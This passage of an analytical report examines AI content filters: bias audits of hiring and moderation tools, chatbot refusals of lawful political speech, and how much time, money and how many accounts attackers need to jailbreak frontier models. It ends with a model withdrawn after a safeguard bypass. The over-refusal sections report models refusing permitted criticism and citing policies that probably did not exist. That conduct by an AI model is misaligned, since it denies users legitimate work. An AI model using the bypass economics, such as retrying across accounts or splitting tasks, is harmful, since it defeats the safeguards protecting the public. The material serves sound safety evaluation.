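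A low ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination, as *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) points out. Suppose 400 applicants in the first group and 267 in the second were qualified, and the assistant recommended only qualified people. It would then have chosen about 75% of the qualified people in each group, but the ratio would still be 0.67. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) includes a separate measure for this, the difference between the groups' success rates among people who deserved to succeed. But someone has to decide who deserved it, and that judgement may itself be biased.

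Even an audit of millions of outputs can miss bias if it pools them. Bommasani and colleagues studied 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened with software from one company, pymetrics, that scored applicants on how they played online games. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. When the researchers checked each position separately, as US guidelines call for, 10.6% of the positions with enough data failed the rule for Black applicants. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

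Auditors can also change one detail of an application and run the model again. Comparing the two answers can expose bias in a single decision, but a live filter has only one answer. *AgentFairBench* (2026) gave AI agents matched profiles with different names. The ratio fell below the line in one of 34 test conditions, at 0.774. In that condition, a version of Claude Sonnet selected 50% of the profiles with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black women. The study used only 24 invented profiles, so the result is a reason to test further but weak evidence about real hiring.

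Disparities can also change with small details of how a company uses a model. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that models favoured white software engineers over equally qualified Black ones when allowed to decline to choose between them, but this pattern didn't hold when the models had to choose. An audit of the model alone may therefore miss disparities that arise in a particular employer's setup.

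Reducing bias means changing the model or the decision process, because there is no bad output to remove. One method is to train the model on matched pairs. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used tweets with the same meaning in standard American English and African American English, and trained the model to rate both authors' traits alike. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* describes training a résumé scorer to be fair even though people's biased judgements had shaped its training data. Such training helps but may not be enough. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built, and its games didn't explicitly include applicants' race, yet Bommasani and colleagues still found disparities. Employers can also have people review rejected applicants, and repeat the audit as the applicants change.

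Audits also need to know who belongs to which group. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants hadn't stated their race.

### What audits of moderation services have found

Hate speech can appear in a single text, so companies sell filters for it. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five widely used services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, using four sets of examples that were half hateful and half harmless. They measured errors overall and for eight groups. They also swapped the group named in neutral sentences to see whether the scores changed, and estimated how much each word contributed to a score.

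The table shows results for two of the four sets, one of openly abusive comments and the other of real posts that mostly imply their prejudice.

| Service | Open abuse: harmless flagged | Open abuse: hateful missed | Implied prejudice: harmless flagged | Implied prejudice: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
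| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Google's service caught nearly all the open abuse but also flagged most of the harmless comments. Amazon's and Jigsaw's services did best on open abuse but missed far more of the implied abuse. These error rates come from deliberately difficult examples and would probably be lower on everyday posts.

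Some of the errors came from badly set thresholds. On a set of mostly machine-written examples, Perspective usually scored hateful sentences higher than harmless ones, but at the threshold used it missed 75% of the hate and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless text. A website owner could have caught much more of the hate by lowering the threshold. Hartmann and colleagues ask the companies to give customers better guidance on setting thresholds.

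The services often treated the name of a group as a sign of hate. They flagged too much harmless speech about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, as well as slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves and replies to hate speech. In the worst case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 of the 400 were hateful. The services also missed a lot of implied hate against LGBTQIA+ people and often missed hate against disabled people. Microsoft's service tended to miss hate against Asian and Latin American people.

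These services have changed since 2024, and Jigsaw has announced the retirement of Perspective, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026). Many websites are replacing such classifiers with language models that read a written policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether this helps with slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. The study gave four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the targeted groups had labelled every post as reclaimed or derogatory.

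The systems' agreement with those labels was close to chance, with kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. For the slur against Black people, almost every system agreed with the labellers less often than chance would predict. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only when Chance and Chang added explicit definitions to the instructions. WildGuard, a filter from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, though its makers designed it to check requests to chatbots.

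The definitions changed the models' explanations more than the quality of their decisions. Google's ShieldGemma improved most after Chance and Chang told it that reclaimed language wasn't a violation. But the scores it gave fell for derogatory posts as well as for posts that used reclaimed language, so the effect was much like raising the threshold for flagging a post.

The labellers had an advantage over the filters because the researchers asked them to assume that the author belonged to the group. A filter on a website usually can't check that, just as a cyber filter can't check whether a tester has a contract. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which supplied the posts, reports that even members of these groups disagree among themselves. The general-purpose models were old by late 2026, so the latest models may do better.

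Changing only the group named in a sentence can also change the verdict. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested this by swapping the group named in hateful sentences and comparing four models' answers. The swap changed the verdict on 10.5% of the sentences for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax. Three of the four were more likely to miss hate when it targeted women. The wide range between models suggests that uneven treatment isn't inevitable when using a language model.

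Chatbots' own refusals have a similar problem. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that models often protected prominent racial and religious groups well but were more vulnerable to prompts attacking disabled people. They also sometimes applied their safety rules to harmless statements, including one in which the writer called Judaism their heritage and identity.

A company that picks a moderation filter is also picking a definition of harm. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.56) among three automated judges and a separate accuracy measure. ShieldGemma flagged more answers about chemical weapons and explosives, while WildGuard was more sensitive to hate speech and sexual harassment. Chance and Chang argue that whether a post using reclaimed slurs stays up depends less on a website's stated policy than on which supplier's filter the website bought.

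### The free-expression dispute

Critics of AI filtering object that companies refuse lawful speech under private rules that users can't challenge. There is strong evidence that such refusals happen, but it comes mostly from tests of chatbots' own behaviour, so it reflects the effects of training more than those of separate filters.

In 2024 The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, gave six major chatbots 268 prompts on lawful but contested topics, such as transgender athletes and the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. According to FIRE, a US free-speech organisation, the chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts, and about 25% when the think tank repeated the test a year later. The think tank's report *That Violates My Policies* (2025) attributes many of the earlier refusals to vague and overly broad company rules. It ranks xAI's Grok 4 as the most open of eight chatbots,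 and models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek as the most restrictive.

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* describes a larger test by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on its platforms. The Board asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. The models refused 14% of these requests when the target was in a country that tolerates such criticism, and 34% when it was in one that punishes it. The researchers queried the models from Australia in March 2026, so no Thai or Saudi law applied to them. Gemini 3 Pro still refused to write a flyer against the king of Thailand, citing the law against insulting him.

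The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows how often five of them refused to write the critical flyers and poems.

| Model | Countries that tolerate criticism | Countries that punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The two Gemini models behaved very differently, so a deliberate company-wide policy is an unlikely explanation. The Board says it can't identify the cause but mentions biased training data as one possibility. Separate research covered by PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* suggests that government-influenced text in other languages can affect American models trained on it.

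The Board switched off the cloud providers' optional content filters, so its figures measure the models alone. Those filters might serve users better than a model's refusal in one respect, because they return a code showing that a filter acted. Models in the test sometimes refused by citing a policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. A user who asked only once could not have discovered that the policy probably didn't exist.

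The complaint about appeals is also partly justified. People whose posts Meta removes can ask for a review and may eventually reach the Oversight Board, whereas chatbot users generally have no outside body to appeal to. Anthropic notifies users when a filter has moved their request to a weaker model, but the notice doesn't let them contest the decision. The Board wants AI companies to tell users when a legal restriction, a company policy or a government request has affected an answer.

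Governments can press companies to change what their chatbots say in several ways. FIRE describes a letter from a state attorney general, Andrew Bailey, who called a chatbot's unflattering ranking of Trump objectively wrong, citing Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem, among other things. Bailey didn't sue, but FIRE argues that the threat alone put pressure on the company to change its answers. In July 2026 The Future of Free Speech opposed a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy on "suppression of accuracy in AI systems", arguing that it would violate the First Amendment. Calvet-Bademunt (2026) points out in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* that governments in other countries also shape what chatbots say, and that many companies apply one set of policies worldwide. The US government can also force a model off the market, as it did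 with Fable 5 in June.

Companies can reply that choosing what to serve is free expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court's majority treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as speech that the First Amendment protects. Courts haven't settled whether chatbot answers get the same protection. FIRE notes that judges in lawsuits against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, already face the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech at all. Free-speech groups have a reason to want the companies to win, because a rule that stops officials from dictating a chatbot's answers would probably also let its maker refuse to give some. Users can switch to another company's chatbot, but that helps little if most chatbots refuse the same things.

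User safety is another reason to filter, and people disagree far more about what a filter should remove than about whether to have one. The Oversight Board itself has held that companies should remove posts that incite violence. Leaving hate speech up can also limit expression, since its targets may stop taking part. About 80% of the hateful tweets that Tonneau and colleagues collected were still online five months later, including several that called for mass violence.

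Weapons filters raise fewer of these concerns because their rules are narrow. The people they wrongly block are mostly scientists, and withholding a nerve-agent recipe does not stop anyone from criticising a government. Cyber filters are broader and block more legitimate work, but they too restrict technical help rather than opinions.

The more serious worry is that a company could extend the same filters to political speech, or that a government could demand that it do so. The difficulty of defining hate speech does little to prevent this, because censorship can use much simpler rules. A filter needs context to recognise a hateful joke, but it can block almost all criticism of the Thai king by blocking nearly everything about him. A government that wanted this might not care about the false positives.

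Outsiders could check for it by sending the same political requests to a chatbot with its filters on and off. The Oversight Board's test covers the half with the filters off. A company would have to cooperate on the other half, because outside testers can't switch off the filters on its chatbot.

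## How much effort does a determined attacker need?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested. Experts can evidently get past current filters, so the useful question is how much time, skill and money they need, and how many accounts. The effort varies widely. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), its experts took ten minutes to get past one model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to do the same with a model released six months later.

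### From minutes to hours

The ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public. For the newer model, the tester had to develop a new universal jailbreak, and UK AISI expects a novice would have needed far longer. It attributes the change to extra layers of protection, such as Anthropic's classifiers, and to companies working harder to find and fix jailbreaks.

Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, acknowledged in *State of Jailbreaks* that hours are a rough measure of effort. Davies also reported that protection is uneven. With one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. A screenshot of a chatbot writing something vile is therefore poor evidence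 about its weapons filter, because the company may have protected only a few subjects heavily.

More capable models aren't necessarily harder to break. In a public attack competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a test of graduate-level science explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. UK AISI attributes most of the rest to how much companies invest in their defences.

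In spring 2026, UK AISI found a jailbreak that got past the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI reported that the jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in long sessions where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check the final fix because the version it received had a configuration problem.

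By the launch of GPT-5.6 that summer, OpenAI had added activation probes, yet UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Unlike real attackers, the testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning, knew the exact wording of the policy and saw at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Because the testers had this extra access, the result doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 was easier or harder than GPT-5.5 for real attackers to break.

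Such an attack costs little money. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, puts the institute's top salary outside its senior leadership at £145,000, and at that rate six hours of work costs a little over £400. The skill is much harder to find, since this team had spent more than two years attacking the leading companies' safeguards. But once somebody publishes a jailbreak, anyone can use it until the company fixes it, and an attack takes minutes instead of hours.

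### What an automated attack costs

FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, measured robustness by estimating how much money an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It ran the same automated toolkit against four leading models, and the estimates assume the attacker uses that toolkit.

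An attack that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 in every domain tested cost $58 to develop, and one for cyber alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost under $300. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost an attacker more than $14,000.

GPT-5.6 Sol withstood a $14,000 search in the same summer that UK AISI's experts broke its cyber safeguards within hours. The experts' extra access explains some of the difference, but FAR.AI also based its figures on an attacker who puts in little effort. It found that expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models, and FAR.AI held back some of its own attacks. The dollar figures are a fair estimate of what an unskilled person with a good tool would have to spend, but an overestimate for an expert.

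Someone planning harm can choose whichever capable model takes the least effort to misuse, so strong safeguards on Fable 5 make little difference if Grok 4.5 can give them what they need.

### An independent test of three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from hate speech to malware. An open-weight model without safety training wrote the attacks, with no human expert involved. Franco counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. The table covers the two automated methods that Franco ran in full against all three models, for 15,652 attempts per model.

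| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that succeeded, cybersecurity requests only | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Attempts that all five judges rated harmful | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

The newest model did worst overall but did well on cybersecurity. Neither Fable model ever helped develop an exploit, while Opus 4.8 did so in 21.9% of attempts. Fable 5.1's weakest subject was psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. This may be because sharply defined harms are easier to guard against, but Anthropic has also worked much harder to prevent cyber misuse than manipulation.

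Fable 5 did best partly because it often gave no answer at all. The more effective of the two methods revises its requests over several rounds. Among the attempts each model answered, this method succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5, 10.1% against Opus 4.8 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, so Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 here came almost entirely from not answering. The less effective method makes a single persuasive attempt at each request. Among answered attempts, it succeeded 0.7% of the time against Fable 5, 3.1% against Opus 4.8 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1, so Fable 5 was also much harder to persuade.

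The absolute figures depend heavily on which judge reviews the answers. One judge confirmed 20% of the suspected successes it reviewed, while the other four confirmed between 58% and 67%. Fable 5 was the most robust model regardless of how many judges had to agree. The comparison with Fable 5.1 is less certain because Franco attacked that model months later, using a newer attacker. Franco didn't model the filters and account monitoring around Anthropic's public products, and expects them to reduce attackers' real-world success.

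Disguises applied the same way to every request almost never worked. In nearly 47,000 attempts on each of the two older models, they succeeded 0.17% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of the time against Fable 5.

### Repeated tries, and why bans matter

Even a very low success rate can be enough for an attacker who may keep trying. If each try has a chance *p* of getting through and the tries are independent, the chance that all *n* tries fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

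1 − (1 − p)^n

If a filter stops 99.9% of attempts, *p* is 0.1%, and an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table also shows what happens if the company bans each account after 20 tries.

| Chance that one try succeeds | 20 tries (1 account) | 1,000 tries (50 accounts) | 10,000 tries (500 accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
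| 0.1% | 2% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 63% |

With the ban, the same filter leaves a person with one account a 2% chance of success. Raising that to 63% takes 50 accounts, each of which the attacker has to open, steal or buy without the company linking it to the others. Making the classifier ten times better would force the attacker to make ten times as many tries. A company that did both would raise the number of accounts needed to about 500.

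Bans also limit how far published tests apply to ordinary customers. In May 2026, according to The Star, UK AISI's testers got a chatbot to supply an anthrax recipe after sending it thousands of automated prompts. A customer who did the same would run a high risk of being banned first. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported in February 2026 that a fully automated attack had beaten Anthropic's filters for about $330 in computing costs and OpenAI's for about $210. The attack took 660,000 queries against Anthropic's filters and 800,000 against OpenAI's, sent from accounts exempt from bans. The institute advises companies to look for suspicious patterns across their traffic as well as judge each exchange, because improving the classifier alone may not stop such attacks.

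A filter that misses some misuse can still supply the flags that such monitoring needs. On OpenAI's own sets of difficult cases, the monitors for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk biology activity and 80.6% of high-risk cyber activity. Someone who sent ten cyber requests like those in the test would set off about eight flags, and if the misses were independent, the chance of setting off none would be less than one in ten million. An attacker with a jailbreak that gets past the monitor also avoids the flags, though developing the jailbreak usually sets off many.

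The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. Suppose 5% of harmful requests get through half the time and the other 95% never do. The average success rate is 2.5% per try, so the formula predicts a 92% chance of success after 100 tries. For a request picked at random, the real chance is about 5%. Franco's results also suggest that the chances are unequal. Just over half of the successes against the two Fable models came in the first of three rounds of attack, compared with the third or so expected if the chances were equal. An attacker who simply keeps trying will therefore succeed less often than the formula predicts, though one who learns from each failure can do better than it predicts, because *p* rises as they go.

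OpenAI relies on a related argument for cybersecurity. Serious misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so the company says the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each turn needs its own jailbreak. This holds only if failed attempts set the attacker back. If one try in ten succeeds and the attacker can retry freely, a 100-turn attack takes about 1,000 tries, which is tedious but feasible. If a single flag closes the account, the attacker has to succeed 100 times in a row, which is almost impossible. A universal jailbreak works on every turn, which is why OpenAI worries much more about universal jailbreaks than about ones that work for a single task.

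### Does getting past the filter spoil the answer?

A bypass is less useful to an attacker if it makes the model worse at the task. Anthropic found that two attacks on Claude Opus 4 cut its score on a science test from 74% to 49% and 32%. Companies can't count on such losses, though, because other attacks barely reduce the model's performance.

OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours, about 80 years on one chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of the GPT-5.6 models. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. UK AISI's jailbreaks of the same model also appeared to preserve its abilities on public benchmarks. In its 2025 report, the institute said that the forbidden information it obtained with universal jailbreaks was generally about as accurate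 as what a similar model without safeguards would give.

The difference probably comes from how far each attack has to distort the request. A persistent attacker can keep looking for a disguise that causes less loss, so the loss measured for any single attack is a poor guide to how much that attacker will lose.

The filter still reduced what OpenAI's best jailbreak could achieve. With blocking on, the jailbreak at first solved only 10.0% of the tasks, because it had to keep working for hundreds of steps and the safeguards usually interrupted it. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the figure fell to 0%. That result covers only this jailbreak, and UK AISI found others.

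### What the proofs rule out

Some of the difficulty of filtering may be permanent. Ball, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that there are language models that no efficient input filter can protect. An efficient filter is, roughly, one that uses limited computing power, as a filter must if it is to run on every message. An attacker can easily construct prompts that produce harmful answers from these models and that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless prompts, so a company could stop them only by also blocking the harmless prompts they resemble. Ball and colleagues also identified a natural setting in which filtering the output would take an impractical amount of computing.

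The proofs rest on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. Cryptographers make the same kind of assumption whenever they call a code secure, so few people would reject the result because of it.

In practice, a strong model may understand things that a weaker filter can't. UK AISI notes from experience that a more capable model may be easier to attack if its monitor hasn't kept up with it. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't make it safe, and that a filter needs more access than sending the model text and reading its replies.

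This is a serious objection to relying on external filters alone, but there are good reasons to doubt that filtering is futile. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that Claude or GPT is one of them. A company can also narrow the gap between filter and model by using a stronger classifier on doubtful cases, as the cascades already do. And even if an undetectable prompt exists, a novice may not find it before losing their account.

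The conclusion also gives some support to activation probes, which read the model's internal states and so aren't external in the same sense. In practice, though, UK AISI still got past the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which included probes.

An attacker can also get past filters without cryptography by splitting a harmful task into harmless parts. For example, a burglar could ask one company's chatbot how a particular alarm works and another company's how to sell antique silver abroad. Neither company's filters or account monitoring would catch the plan, because each company sees only one harmless question.

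An attacker who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions has to know how to divide it and combine the answers, which takes much of the expertise that a novice lacks. Some parts are also hard to make look innocent, because a question about a specific laboratory failure reveals much more about the attacker's purpose than a request for background does.

OpenAI has started to test its safeguards on whole projects. It wrote four scenarios involving novel biological threats, with advice from independent experts, and had red teamers attempt six stand-in tasks. The safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts. If a project needed five such prompts and the misses were independent, the chance of all five passing would be about one in a million. The real chance is probably higher, because someone who has found an innocent wording for one step is likely to find one for the next. The test can't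 cover a project in which no single prompt looks important.

### Open-weight models and resold access

An attacker can also switch to a model without filters. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

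UK AISI's strongest evidence comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. On these, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The simulation had no active defenders, and the institute treats it as the weaker of the two comparisons.

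Safeguards barely hindered these tests, and the open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

A filter on the strongest model therefore mostly delays attackers. In cybersecurity, defenders have a few months to find and repair flaws with the new model before attackers get similar help without restrictions. The delay may be longer for the largest advances. UK AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the jump it measured in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its comparison also covers only cybersecurity, so the delay in biology could be quite different.

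Developers of open-weight models have few ways to respond, because users can easily strip out refusal training and nobody can recall or repair a downloaded copy. Leaving harmful material out of the training data may help. UK AISI reported early evidence that this can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones, but it wasn't clear how precise or effective the method could be.

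Resold or stolen access gets round less of the protection. Requests sent through a reseller or with a stolen key still go to the company's model and through its live filter. But the attacker can avoid a ban by moving to another account that appears to belong to somebody else. In the formula for repeated tries, this increases *n* but doesn't change *p*. That can be enough, as it was for the hacktivist who worked for a month on stolen keys. Banning a reseller can also cut off its honest customers, and the platform that offered Claude to virologists was back within days of Anthropic's ban.

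### Novices, criminals and states

Filters help most against novices. UK AISI notes that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with small budgets. Some evidence suggests that the help filters withhold would matter to these attackers. In a UK AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory, some using leading AI models and some using only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times higher with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one person in ten succeeded with only the internet, about one in three would succeed with AI. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, so the figure overstates how much closer AI brought anyone to recovering a virus.

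Filtering protects against misuse only while every sufficiently capable model has it. FAR.AI found that a person could get some components of its successful attacks on the weaker models from public forums in about fifteen minutes.

Skilled criminals have the resources for every attack described here, but they want results quickly and cheaply. The attackers in Anthropic's threat report caused harm using Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. If UK AISI's tests are a good guide, by June 2026 GLM-5.2 could give attackers help similar to that of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, with no filter and no risk of a ban. A strict filter on the newest model can still deny criminals its additional abilities for some months. OpenAI accordingly aims part of its safeguards at moderately skilled people with few resources who attack large numbers of poorly defended targets. That is sensible, but last year's models are often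 good enough for these attackers.

A state can pay for the kind of team that has beaten every system so far. UK AISI's red team is only part of an organisation with roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding. A hostile government could hire comparable people, run open-weight models on its own computers or train its own models. Filters are unlikely to stop it from getting answers to particular questions, but they may slow down large operations, because sustained use of a guarded model requires a jailbreak that keeps working and accounts that aren't banned. OpenAI judges that mid-tier states, as well as terrorist and criminal groups, still lack the skills, staff, equipment or money to carry out the worst cyberattacks it prepares for without being detected, so delaying their access to better models has some value. A government that wants to keep a weapons programme secret also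 has reason to avoid American chatbots, since the company that runs one may report what it finds to the authorities, as Anthropic did in the chikungunya case.

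## How serious is a given bypass, and who decides?

Experts can get past current filters, so a company or government that learns of a new bypass has to judge how much it matters. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government judged the same bypass very differently, and Claude Fable 5 went off the market three days after its release.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9. The same day it gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

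Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces what followed to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Jassy raised the problem on June 11, after the administration asked Amazon for feedback, according to Politico, as retold in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*.

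On Friday senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argued that they had misunderstood the finding and that it was much narrower than a jailbreak that removes all the safeguards. The officials had also taken Amazon's evidence to the National Security Agency, which believed it showed a serious vulnerability, according to an unnamed White House official. A senior official said the White House had begged Anthropic for hours that day to cooperate, but a person familiar with the company's position said Anthropic got 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat.

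Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with the government and trained a new classifier. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after what Miller (2026) describes in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* as a Commerce Department review of national security concerns. Fable 5 returned the next day.

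Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. That figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones. The classifier also raises more false alarms on routine coding. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, its view is hard to reconcile with the department's decision to act against the model.

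### Why the government stepped in

Lutnick's letter warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. It didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

Officials gave further reasons in the press. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust* reports that they had begun considering sanctions weeks earlier over who could use Mythos. Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations that would get early access, and officials had approved it. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more already had access, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off that company's access, and a person close to Anthropic denied that it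 had withheld the name. By the time Amazon's warning arrived, officials saw the problem as the latest in a series of lapses. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes a senior official who blamed Anthropic's reaction to the concerns more than the flaw itself.

The scope of the order fits this account. A dispute over who had received Mythos 5 is a reason to restrict it, but a hole in Fable 5's filters is not, because Mythos users already had looser filters by design. Before lifting the controls, the administration also required Anthropic both to account for everyone who had received Mythos and to strengthen Fable's protections. The filter's failure probably determined the order's timing, but it's doubtful that the failure alone would have led to the order.

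Anthropic and the US government had also clashed earlier in 2026. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist.

The legal basis for the order is uncertain. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Other specialists pointed out that a company usually doesn't export a chatbot, because customers use it remotely, and the regulations don't cover remote access. Anthropic complied within hours, so the order worked even though it might not have survived a legal challenge.

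An executive order of June 2 had already set up a voluntary scheme and given officials 60 days to work out which models needed extra scrutiny. One official accused Anthropic of not complying with the scheme, which was ten days old and not yet fully in effect. In October an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, concluded that the administration's actions amounted to a licensing system.

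### Was it a serious bypass?

Anthropic's main defence is that the bypass gave users nothing they couldn't already get from other models. In the company's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

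This is good evidence of what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, but weaker evidence of what someone else could have got with the same technique. The flaws in the report may have been easy ones because the researchers pointed the model at easy code. To find out, a tester would have to use the bypass on very hard targets and compare the results with those of an unguarded Mythos 5. OpenAI ran such a test on its own best jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison it describes is with weaker models.

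The exploit demonstration is also awkward for Anthropic because the policy it published days later puts writing exploits in a category that Fable 5 should block. By that standard the filter failed, even if Haiku 4.5 could have written the same code. The two sides were partly answering different questions. Officials asked whether the safeguards had held, as Anthropic had promised, while Anthropic asked whether the failure made anyone more dangerous. The safeguards hadn't held, but on the published evidence the failure didn't make anyone more dangerous.

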